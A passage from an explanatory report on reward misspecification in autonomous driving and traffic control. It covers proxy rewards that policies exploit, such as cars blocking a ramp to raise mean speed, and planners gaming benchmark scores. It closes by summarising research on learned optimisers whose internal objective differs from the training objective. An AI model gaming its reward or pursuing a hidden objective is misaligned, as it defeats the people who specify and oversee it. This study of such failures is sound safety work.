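| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
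| Merge, concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The two detectors that work best on the other errors do little better than chance on the conceptual error, the one that blocks the ramp. The third detector does better on the conceptual error but worse on the other three, so a developer who did not know which fault was present could not know which detector to choose. The samples are also very small. The best figure, 88.9 per cent, comes from a detector that correctly ordered 24 of 27 pairs of policies.

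The test was easier than real use would be, because one of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones. Such a detector would still have some value as an alarm, but it could not support a claim that a policy is safe.

### Proxies that fail under pressure

Mean speed is a more troubling reward than an obviously bad one because it looks reasonable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) try to define what makes it look reasonable and when it stops being reasonable.

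Their definition begins with a base policy, which is some existing way of acting, such as ordinary human driving. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy counts as a correlated proxy if the two rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

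$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{base}, R)$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward, scaled to work as an average per step. The old policy sets a practical threshold, because if training on the proxy leaves people worse off than they were under that policy, the developers would have done better to keep it.

In the merge simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of human driving as the base policy and found that mean speed correlated positively with short commutes. Pan and colleagues had measured a negative correlation between the same two rewards in runs of their own trained policies. The two results are compatible because people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so in human traffic a higher mean speed usually means shorter commutes. Training took the cars into situations where that was no longer true. In most of their other tasks, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even though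 the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in the trained policy, so checking the correlation would not have been enough to detect it.

The proposed remedy is to keep the new policy near situations that the base policy also reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ gives the share of time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

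$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{base}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{base}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

and prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Write $g$ for the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde g$ for its gain in the proxy, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

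The numerator is the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for leaving familiar situations. The penalty is smaller when the correlation is stronger.

Suppose an automated car stands still on the ramp in 1 step out of 1,000 under human driving, and in half of all steps under a blocking policy. If we treat "standing" and "not standing" as the only two situations, $\chi^2$ is about 249. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by about 9.5 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any benefit. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of difference, is only about 2.8 here, because it grows much more slowly when a policy spends its time in rare situations.

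Training with the penalty worked well on the merge. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands, and values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Human-driving base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on mean speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Penalty on difference in actions only (chi-squared) | −1.29 |
| Penalty on difference in situations and actions (chi-squared) | −1.15 |
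| Trained directly on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on mean speed alone gave a result about 25 times worse than human driving. With the full penalty, the policy achieved more than four fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. A penalty on actions alone did nearly as well in traffic but did not improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic tasks. A variant that compared only situations, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, had a good median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

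The table shows each method at its best setting, but finding that setting required the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy does not have. The bound gives no guarantee for a policy that enters situations the base policy never reaches. The method also depends on a base policy that people already accept, though this may be less of a problem on roads than elsewhere, since most learned controllers there replace a hand-written one that has run for years.

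### How many crashes a driving reward allows

Mean speed on a ramp is a laboratory example. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars to find out how common such faults were in rewards that researchers had actually used. They studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

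One check by Knox and colleagues compares two imaginary trips. In the first, the car drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher total.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is an extreme case. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 2 if the car moves fully onto the pavement, but only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, while one that stays parked earns 0. Nearly all the points lost by crashing are those the car would have earned over the remaining 500 metres.

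For the two rewards that did rank parking above crashing, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes it would take to reverse the order. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally when

$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

which gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{parked} - G_{crash}}{G_{success} - G_{parked}}$$

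This ratio is the number of successful trips per crash. Adding a half to it for the unfinished trip and multiplying by the route length gives the distance per crash.

In a 2018 study of road junctions by Isele and colleagues, the reward subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Crossing takes about 4 seconds and 20 metres, so a success scores 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. A crash therefore scores 9.1 less than waiting and a success scores 1.8 more, so about five successful crossings offset one crash. Under this reward, a policy that crashes less often than about once every 110 metres scores higher than one that waits.

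The time limit affects the answer as much as the collision penalty does, so a reviewer who looked only at the penalty would miss part of the problem. The same study allowed 60 seconds at junctions where the view was blocked. If the other figures stay the same, waiting then scores −3, and two successes per crash are enough to make driving worthwhile.

The stricter of the two rewards corresponded to about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States, and found that a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still be acceptable under that reward.

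Developers have a practical reason to use such small penalties. Early in training a policy crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the policy may learn to stay still and never learn to drive. The penalty in the junction example would have to be about 9 million instead of 10 to require 100,000 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues accept this difficulty but argue that it should be solved through the training method. Developers could start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The final reward would then reflect the risk that people are willing to accept.

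Another common fault was to reward a style of driving instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by penalising lane changes or any distance from the centre of the lane. Such terms speed up learning and are usually consistent with good driving, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The safety term in the Interstate 24 reward is similar, because it scores the numbers on the signs instead of what drivers do.

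Rewarding results is not easy either. If the reward is the proportion of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second. To combine unlike results, Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all into money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation already valued preventing a statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. This would at least make the weight given to each result explicit, so that people could argue about it.

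These were research projects in simulators, one of them a racing game, so the findings describe the habits of the field from which car makers hire, not what car makers install. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design of driving rewards still received too little attention, and added that the same limitations affect the objective functions of conventional planners.

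### Whom a signal reward leaves out

Designers of traffic-signal rewards can choose from several proxies. A queue reward subtracts the number of waiting cars, and a delay reward subtracts the time that cars lose. Pressure is the number of vehicles on the roads into a junction minus the number on the roads out, and a pressure reward encourages green phases that reduce this difference. Unless the designers add another term, a pedestrian waiting at a push button changes none of these numbers, and a full bus counts the same as a car with one occupant.

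The reward counts cars on side roads, but a controller can still keep a few of them waiting because stopping the main road would incur a larger penalty. Suppose the reward is −1 for each queuing car at each ten-second step, with a discount factor of 0.95, and one car is waiting on a side road. If the lights never change, the total discounted penalty is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. To let the car out, the controller has to stop a busy three-lane main road for, say, 18 seconds. If one car a second arrives there and 1.5 a second can leave on green, 18 cars queue up and the queue takes another 36 seconds to clear, for a discounted penalty of about 43. The policy that collects the most reward therefore keeps the side-road car waiting until two more cars join it, which could take a very long time late at night on a quiet street.

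A delay reward gives much the same result, because adding up the queuing cars over time is one way to measure delay. A controller that always serves the direction with the most pressure would also keep the car waiting while the main road had a net pressure above 1. The hand-written controller could not keep it waiting this way, because its maximum green is 40 seconds.

The model and the reward can omit the same thing, as in Laval and Zhou's *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning* (2019). They trained signals on a simulated grid of streets where vehicles are the only road users. The reward is the flow of vehicles through the junction, minus the flow that a simple longest-queue-first rule would achieve in equally dense traffic. The signals must hold each green for a minimum time and briefly show red in all directions between greens, but there is no maximum wait.

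Drivers in this simulation turn at random and every street is alike, so a policy has no side roads to neglect. A policy could pass every test in such a grid and still strand the car in the example above. Laval and Zhou built this deliberately simple model to study traffic flow, not to control a real city, and it can't show how often signal researchers leave people out. Measuring that would take an audit like the one Knox and colleagues did for driving.

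The study also found a problem that reading the reward would not reveal. Policies trained with vehicles on more than 75 per cent of the road space performed very poorly in all conditions. Laval and Zhou suspect that in such heavy traffic even a bad policy sends more vehicles forward than the next street can take. The flow, and therefore the reward, then hardly depends on the policy, so the policy can learn almost nothing from training. They recommend leaving congested traffic out of the training data, and in their model the policies trained in light traffic also did best in heavy traffic. An assessor would want evidence that this holds on the actual road network, since congestion is the reason for installing the system.

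### Getting the reward from a description

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly asked language models to write reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested this on the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues had used. They gave Google's Gemini 3 a description of the task and compared the reward function it wrote with a known one, using a score that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The score measures how closely two reward functions' rankings of the same set of trips agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

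When the known reward was mean speed alone, the model's version scored 0.94 with a description that a careful official might plausibly write. When the known reward balanced mean speed against safe distances between cars, the score was 0.27. Ignoring ties, this means the two rewards ranked about 64 per cent of pairs of trips in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A much more detailed description, written by a model that had read the known reward's code, did not help, and the score was 0.17.

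Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which one language model plays the person who wants the system, another plays an adviser, and together they list the quantities that matter. The program then invents pairs of outcomes, such as higher speed with smaller gaps against lower speed with larger gaps. A person or a language model chooses between them, and the program fits the weights to the choices. This did much better than writing the reward directly on the insulin task. On the traffic task with safe distances, it scored −0.03 with the plausible description and 0.20 with the detailed one. A language model made the choices in the tests with written descriptions, so those tests did not measure how well road engineers would do.

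The trade-off between safe distance and speed is about the most basic in road traffic, and it is discouraging that a written description conveyed it so badly. The model's high scores on mean speed also call for caution, because that measure led Pan's larger networks to block the ramp, and a reward that matches its specification perfectly can still repeat a mistake in it.

The score can also miss differences between rewards, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the 500 trips for each comparison from policies that were learning from the known reward. They did not train policies on the new rewards, because of the computation required. Two rewards could agree on all those trips, as mean speed and commute time do in ordinary traffic, but disagree about a situation that only a policy trained on the new reward would learn to reach.

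### Would tuning have caught it?

An experienced engineer may object that nobody would install the policy that blocks the ramp, because anyone who watched the simulation for a minute would notice the stationary cars, change the reward and train again. Some evidence supports this view. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving policies they reviewed, and think trial and error had probably removed them. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by hand until the policy behaved well. The Interstate 24 team also chose its weights by trying combinations in simulation.

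Tuning of this kind catches gross faults, and a developer who skipped it would be reckless. But it fits the reward to the test conditions. With the invented numbers for the ramp, a tester who always simulated five waiting cars would see them merge every time and have no reason to change anything. The fault would appear when only two cars were waiting, as might happen on a quiet morning.

Knox and colleagues suspect that developers usually tune the reward with short training runs and then train the final policy for longer. Developers may also enlarge the network after tuning. Pan and colleagues found their sudden shifts by enlarging the network. Even when a reward looked harmless with a small network, those results did not predict what a larger one would do.

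Tuning also needs some standard other than the reward, or the tester could not tell that a high-scoring policy was bad. Often this standard is the developer's impression of whether the traffic looks right. That impression in effect becomes the objective, and it may never appear in the documents a safety assessor receives. Knox and colleagues would allow developers to change the true reward after watching a policy only if what they saw changed their understanding of the result they wanted. For example, if developers discover that they care about the longest wait as well as the average, they should add it to the reward. They learn little about what the policy will do elsewhere if they only adjust a weight until the animation looks better.

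To detect the problem of the car waiting on the side road, the tester would need to simulate a junction with a quiet side street and run the simulation until the wait became unreasonably long. The tester would also need to record the longest wait at the junction, because the average delay would still look excellent.

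## Vehicle planners that learn their cost function from data

A planner's learned cost function gets its trade-offs from recorded driving. Nobody has written these trade-offs down, so a developer cannot read them as they could with a written reward they had tuned.

Earlier stages of the driving system detect nearby road users and predict where they will go. The planner then picks a path, and a controller carries it out. Ordinary code usually generates the candidate paths and selects the one with the lowest cost, and a reviewer can check this code line by line. But the code would work just as well with a bad cost function, because it selects the lowest-cost path whether or not the costs make sense.

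### The price of passing a cyclist

Suppose a planner has two ways past a cyclist. Path A takes 20 seconds and leaves a gap of 1.5 metres. Path B takes 18 seconds and leaves 0.8 metres. The cost is the time plus a weight $w$ divided by the clearance:

$$c_A = 20 + \frac{w}{1.5}, \qquad c_B = 18 + \frac{w}{0.8}$$

B has the lower cost whenever $w$ is below about 3.4. With $w = 3$, the extra 70 centimetres offset 1.75 seconds, which is less than the two seconds they take, so the car squeezes past. With $w = 4$, they offset 2.3 seconds, so the car takes the wider path. The choice of path depends on $w$, and if engineers fit $w$ to recorded driving, it depends on what the recordings contain.

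### Inferring a cost from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward or cost function from behaviour, such as recorded human driving, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. For example, a cost of zero for every path is consistent with anything a driver does.

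The usual way to choose among them is the principle of maximum entropy. It selects the probability distribution over paths that matches the recordings on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the measured features of a path $\tau$, such as its duration or closeness to a cyclist, and $\bar\phi_i$ their averages in the human data. The task is to maximise the entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ while keeping $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi_i(\tau) = \bar\phi_i$ for every feature and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. With a multiplier $w_i$ for each feature and $\lambda$ for the total, setting the derivative to zero gives

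$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 - \lambda - \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\tau) = 0$$

and therefore

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad c(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers have become the weights of a cost function, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. The model thus allows for drivers who don't always take the best path, but it treats expensive mistakes as rare.

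Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. For one recorded path $\tau^*$, the slope of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\tau^*)}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_p[\phi_i] - \phi_i(\tau^*)$$

which is the form that *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives, with the signs changed from reward to cost. If the model would pass cyclists more closely than the human did, $w$ goes up. In a scene without a cyclist the clearance term is zero for every path, so both parts are zero and the scene teaches nothing about $w$.

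With only paths A and B to choose from, the model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{\,2-0.583w})$. If drivers chose A 95 per cent of the time, the best fit is $w \approx 8.5$, however rare cyclists are, as long as there are enough examples. But engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, to stop training from fitting noise. With an invented penalty of $0.0005\,w^2$ per scene, the result depends heavily on how often a cyclist appears:

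| Share of scenes with the cyclist | Fitted $w$ | Path the planner takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | A |
| 1% | 3.0 | B |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | B |

The drivers' behaviour was the same in all three cases. In the lower two rows, a planner that always takes the lowest-cost path would pass every cyclist at 0.8 metres, although only one driver in twenty did so.

### Baidu's automatic tuning

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs an open-source driving platform called Apollo. Its planner first fixes the car's path along the road and then the speed along that path. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that dozens of vehicles used the planner and had driven about 68,000 kilometres by May 2018.

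Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how Baidu replaced manual tuning of the cost function. They assume that a human driver's path usually ranks near the top of the possible paths in the same situation. For each recorded moment, the program samples random alternatives and compares each with the human's path. If the human's path has the higher cost, the whole difference counts as error. If it has the lower cost, widening the gap counts only 5 per cent as much. Comparing paths within the same moment keeps differences between, say, motorway and city driving from distorting the weights.

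The cost function is a small neural network with 21 inputs and 15 hidden units. It is applied at 18 points in time, and training also sets the weight of each point. The training data came from over 1,000 hours of recorded expert driving. After the team removed moments with no obstacles or changes of speed, 718 million frames remained. This filtering reduces the problem in the table above because it raises the share of scenes in which obstacles matter. The published inputs include the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed of obstacles to steer around, but not whether an obstacle is a cyclist or a parked car. If drivers often pass parked cars closely, a shared clearance cost would lead the planner to pass slow cyclists closely too.

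In the reported case study, the learned cost function only set the car's speed along a path the planner had already chosen, so it could determine how fast the car passed a cyclist but not how closely. The team also trained a second cost function on the same data by another method. The car never collided when using either function in more than 3,400 simulated cases, so an assessor could not have distinguished them by counting collisions. However, the first function kept changes in forward acceleration within the team's limit 98 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the second. The team also reports more than 25,000 miles on the road between April and July 2018 with "good performance", but doesn't say how often a driver had to take over.

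### Larger networks as cost functions

Motional, a US company that develops self-driving cars, tested a planner with a larger learned score on the Las Vegas Strip. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand-written generator that proposes 50 to 150 paths and a hand-written filter that removes unsafe ones. A network with about 88,700 adjustable numbers then scores the rest by the maximum-entropy method. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it. The result is encouraging, but the distance is far too short to measure crash risk.

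None of the network's six groups of features measures the gap at the side of the car. One gives the time until a predicted collision, ignoring anything more than four seconds away, but it does not register a cyclist whom the car will narrowly miss, because no collision is predicted. The team was mainly interested in following the car ahead and removed scenes with lane changes or large deviations from the lane, so this choice of features made sense for the project. It would need to be reviewed if someone later used the same score for overtaking.

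The team also addressed unbalanced data directly, by multiplying each scene's training error by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the human's path. A scene with $p = 0.9$ keeps 1 per cent of its error and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 81 per cent, so unusual scenes count for more. Leaving out this weighting raised the collision rate in simulation from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. When the team removed the feature for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, the car stayed slightly closer to the human's path but scored worse on safety. Imitating a safe driver more exactly therefore does not always produce safer driving.

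Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, went further and used no list of features. Their network, developed at Uber, uses laser scans and a detailed map to produce a grid of costs for every place the car could be at each future moment. The planner samples curves and speeds that a car could physically follow, adds up the grid values along each one and chooses the one with the lowest total. Training only pushes the total for the human's path below the totals for the others, without using correct values for the grid. A separate training objective covers detecting other vehicles and predicting their movements.

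Zeng and colleagues call the design interpretable because engineers can display the detections, predictions and cost grid. This helps engineers diagnose a failure, since a high cost on an empty patch of road would stand out. But if the grid gives a position 0.8 metres from a cyclist a cost that is, for instance, 40 higher than one 1.5 metres away, engineers can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from the cyclist, the kerb or the habits of the recorded drivers.

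### The brake light on the dashboard

A planner that learns from human driving can also learn to take the right action in response to the wrong cue, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light strongly predicts braking, so the network could learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who caused the human to brake. It would do well on recorded drives, but on the road the light would stay off until the network itself braked.

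The brake light is only an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the previous action as an extra input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not seen, but played worse. They found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game:

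| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Collision counts varied widely between runs, but the same model did worse on all three driving measures. A reviewer who accepted a low error on recorded data as evidence would have approved that model. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network drive with different subsets. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain.

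These experiments concern networks that copy actions directly, but a learned objective can have the same fault. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences depended on the wrong cause, even with many comparisons. In traffic, if most recorded cyclists were on streets with a low speed limit, a cost function might link the drivers' caution to the limit instead of the cyclist. Past positions can also help. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed them from Motional's planner, comfort fell and collisions rose in simulation.

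### Training towards a benchmark

Since 2025, a growing number of research planners have learned from a benchmark score as well as from human driving. The most common is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, from the NAVSIM benchmark, which uses short scenes from recorded drives. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula:

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. If either is zero, the score for the scene is zero. The remaining terms reward a safe time to collision, progress along the route and comfort. The planner *FactorDrive* (2026) adds this score directly to its training reward, along with a term for closeness to the human driver's path.

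None of the score's terms measures the gap to a cyclist. Suppose that both paths in the earlier example pass every check and that the wide pass, which is slower, covers 90 per cent as much road as the close pass. The close pass then scores 100 out of 100 and the wide pass about 96, even though the close pass is the one a cyclist would fear.

Recorded human drivers score 94.8 in the comparison in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026). They lose almost nothing except on progress, where they average 87.5, so a planner can score appreciably higher only by covering more distance. The best planner in that comparison scores 94.7 and averages 99.0 on collisions, which means that it caused a collision in at least 1 per cent of scenes. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a score of 95.54, above the human figure.

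The formula also allows a calculation like the one for crashes per kilometre under a written reward. If a planner matches the human average but causes one collision in 100 scenes, it can make up the loss by raising its progress score by about 2.3 points in the other 99. A hundred four-second scenes amount to less than seven minutes of driving. This somewhat overstates the danger. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, the other vehicles in these simulations repeat their recorded movements and never react, but on a real road some of them would brake. The human drivers also have an advantage, since the recorded traffic had already adapted to them.

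Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested whether training towards scores such as PDMS, which gives no weight to driving in the right direction, makes other aspects of driving worse. They shifted paths sideways into oncoming lanes without changing the speed, and selected 42 pairs of original and shifted paths that matched on the other checks. The shifted paths travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic direction on average, with almost no effect on the score.

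They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter is the total variation in how sharply the planned path turns, in radians:

| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
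| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

For the first four planners, the score rose while jitter increased and direction compliance fell, though Qwen-Drive's fall in compliance could be chance. NoRD improved on all three measures. It chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may have helped, and it started from a much lower score. The table shows that driving can get worse in ways the score doesn't measure, but the losses in direction compliance are small and don't show that planners learned to favour the oncoming lane.

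Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed how the simulator carried out the plans. In the first version, a controller and a simple model of the car followed each plan and smoothed it. In the second, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 69.7 to 83.4 and reduced the number of times it left the road in 288 difficult scenes from 66 to 27. With exact placement, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 78.7 to 39.8 and increased departures from 26 to 111. Both ReCogDrive planners' scores also rose with the controller and fell with exact placement, while NoRD's rose with both.

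A clue comes from earlier runs with exact placement, where more than four fifths of Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down, but the next plan, half a second later, typically set a higher speed than the previous one had projected. Zhu and colleagues haven't established why. Real cars have controllers and can't jump to a planned position, so the runs with a controller are closer to reality, and those with exact placement don't predict what would happen on a road. The result is still awkward for assurance, because an engineer could replace the controller, leave the planner unchanged and assume that the planner's old test results were still valid.

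The newer version of the score, EPDMS, adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. It also gives the planner full marks on any term where the recorded human driver scored zero. A planner therefore loses no marks for crossing a line to get round a parked van if the driver did the same, but it also loses none for repeating the driver's bad habits.

### Searching with a learned score

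A car on the road cannot calculate PDMS, which requires knowing what the traffic will do next. Many recent planners therefore use a network trained to predict the score, and choose the candidate trajectory with the highest prediction. The car is then optimising a learned estimate of a benchmark score that is itself a proxy for good driving.

Xu and colleagues used path-scoring networks to search for better paths as well as to rank existing ones. Their program, TOAD, samples variations of the planner's choice, keeps the one-eighth with the best predicted scores, samples again around those, and repeats. Applied to a planner called DrivoR with DrivoR's own scoring network, the search raised EPDMS from 54.6 to 56.3. With another network, trained only to score a fixed list of paths, the same search lowered EPDMS to 24.7.

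An ordinary ranking test might not have revealed the weakness. On a planner that used the same fixed list, re-ranking with that second network barely changed the result, from 40.9 to 40.3. The search failed because it reached paths on which the network had never been trained. Mean speed on the highway ramp posed the same difficulty, and Xu and colleagues use a similar remedy, penalising paths that stray far from the original choice. They also tried stopping early when the network's confidence fell and accepting a new path only if the original planner's scorer rated it higher. This brought the result back to 54.2, close to where it had started. These results come from research systems in simulation and do not show that any production car has the fault.

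### Weights that a person can read

Hand-set weights also have problems. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe tuning them as painstaking, because an improvement in one situation often causes a regression in another. Baidu's team found that evaluating a single set of weights could take thousands of driving scenarios. In the cyclist example, an engineer might also set $w$ to 3 only because the car looked hesitant at 4, and the car would then pass as close to the cyclist as it did with sparse data.

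A learned score also does not always perform better than a hand-written one. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a hand-written planner scored 56.6 on the harder version of NAVSIM, just above DrivoR with TOAD. The hand-written planner had an advantage because it received the exact positions of other road users, which the learned planners had to work out from sensors. On the easier version, it scored 89.1, well below the best learned planners.

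A reviewer can find the hand-set weight of 3, work out that it values 70 centimetres of a cyclist's space at 1.75 seconds of the passenger's time, and object. The same calculation is possible with a learned weighted sum if the developer provides the weights and feature definitions. With a network like Motional's or Uber's, the trade-off can change from one scene to the next, so the reviewer would have to measure it in each scene, and would first have to think of including a cyclist. A hand-written rule that rejects any path closer than a set distance to a cyclist would rule out path B whatever the weight, but such rules cover only the hazards that someone thought to write a rule about.

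## Whether a trained network can pursue an objective of its own

A planner with a learned cost function searches through paths using code that engineers wrote, whereas a network trained to choose actions directly has no such code. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether training could still produce such a search inside the network, and what its objective would be.

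### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching through possible shapes. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets this definition. A cruise controller could keep a perfect gap by comparing predicted futures or by applying a fixed rule to the radar reading, and a passenger would feel no difference.

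Training is an optimiser by this definition, because it searches for values for the network's adjustable numbers that earn more reward. Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimiser and call what it maximises the base objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimiser (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. Engineers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training.

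In symbols, with $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{mesa}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The first expression describes training, and the second describes the network's own search. $O_{mesa}$ does not appear in the first. Training scores the policy regardless of the objective behind it, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

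One example is the signal policy that might learn to clear the northern approach instead of the longest queue. Hubinger and colleagues give another, in which a network earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, the network may learn to look for red things instead, and then ignore a blue door.

More informative training data does not always determine which goal a network learns. In another example from the same paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light rather than the press, so the data distinguishes the two goals. But a network that maximises presses and one that maximises light will both press as often as they can, and training can distinguish them only by their presses.

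### When search would pay

Hubinger and colleagues also try to say when training would favour a network that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let training have $P$ bits to spend on a task with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search while running costs $f(x)$ of them. Training has to spread the rest over all $N$ situations, whereas the network can spend its whole $x$ on the one it is in. Each situation therefore receives

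$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. With invented values of $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, the best amount of search grows with the variety of the task:

| Kinds of situation | Best $x$ | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 500.05 | 500 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing in a narrow task but doubles the total in the most varied one. This is a toy model, as its inventors admit. Real situations overlap, so a rule learned at one junction usually helps at the next, which weakens the case for search.

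"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists several other conditions that may affect whether a trained network learns to search. A large network can represent more procedures, including search, and memory lets it continue a calculation from one step to the next. Pressure towards compact solutions also favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in every maze. A task that involves predicting people may favour it too, since people plan and a network that models planning could reuse the machinery. A tight limit on computing time per decision works against search, as does a hand-written search elsewhere in the system. Because training improves a network in small steps, a search procedure that is useless until it is nearly complete may never form.

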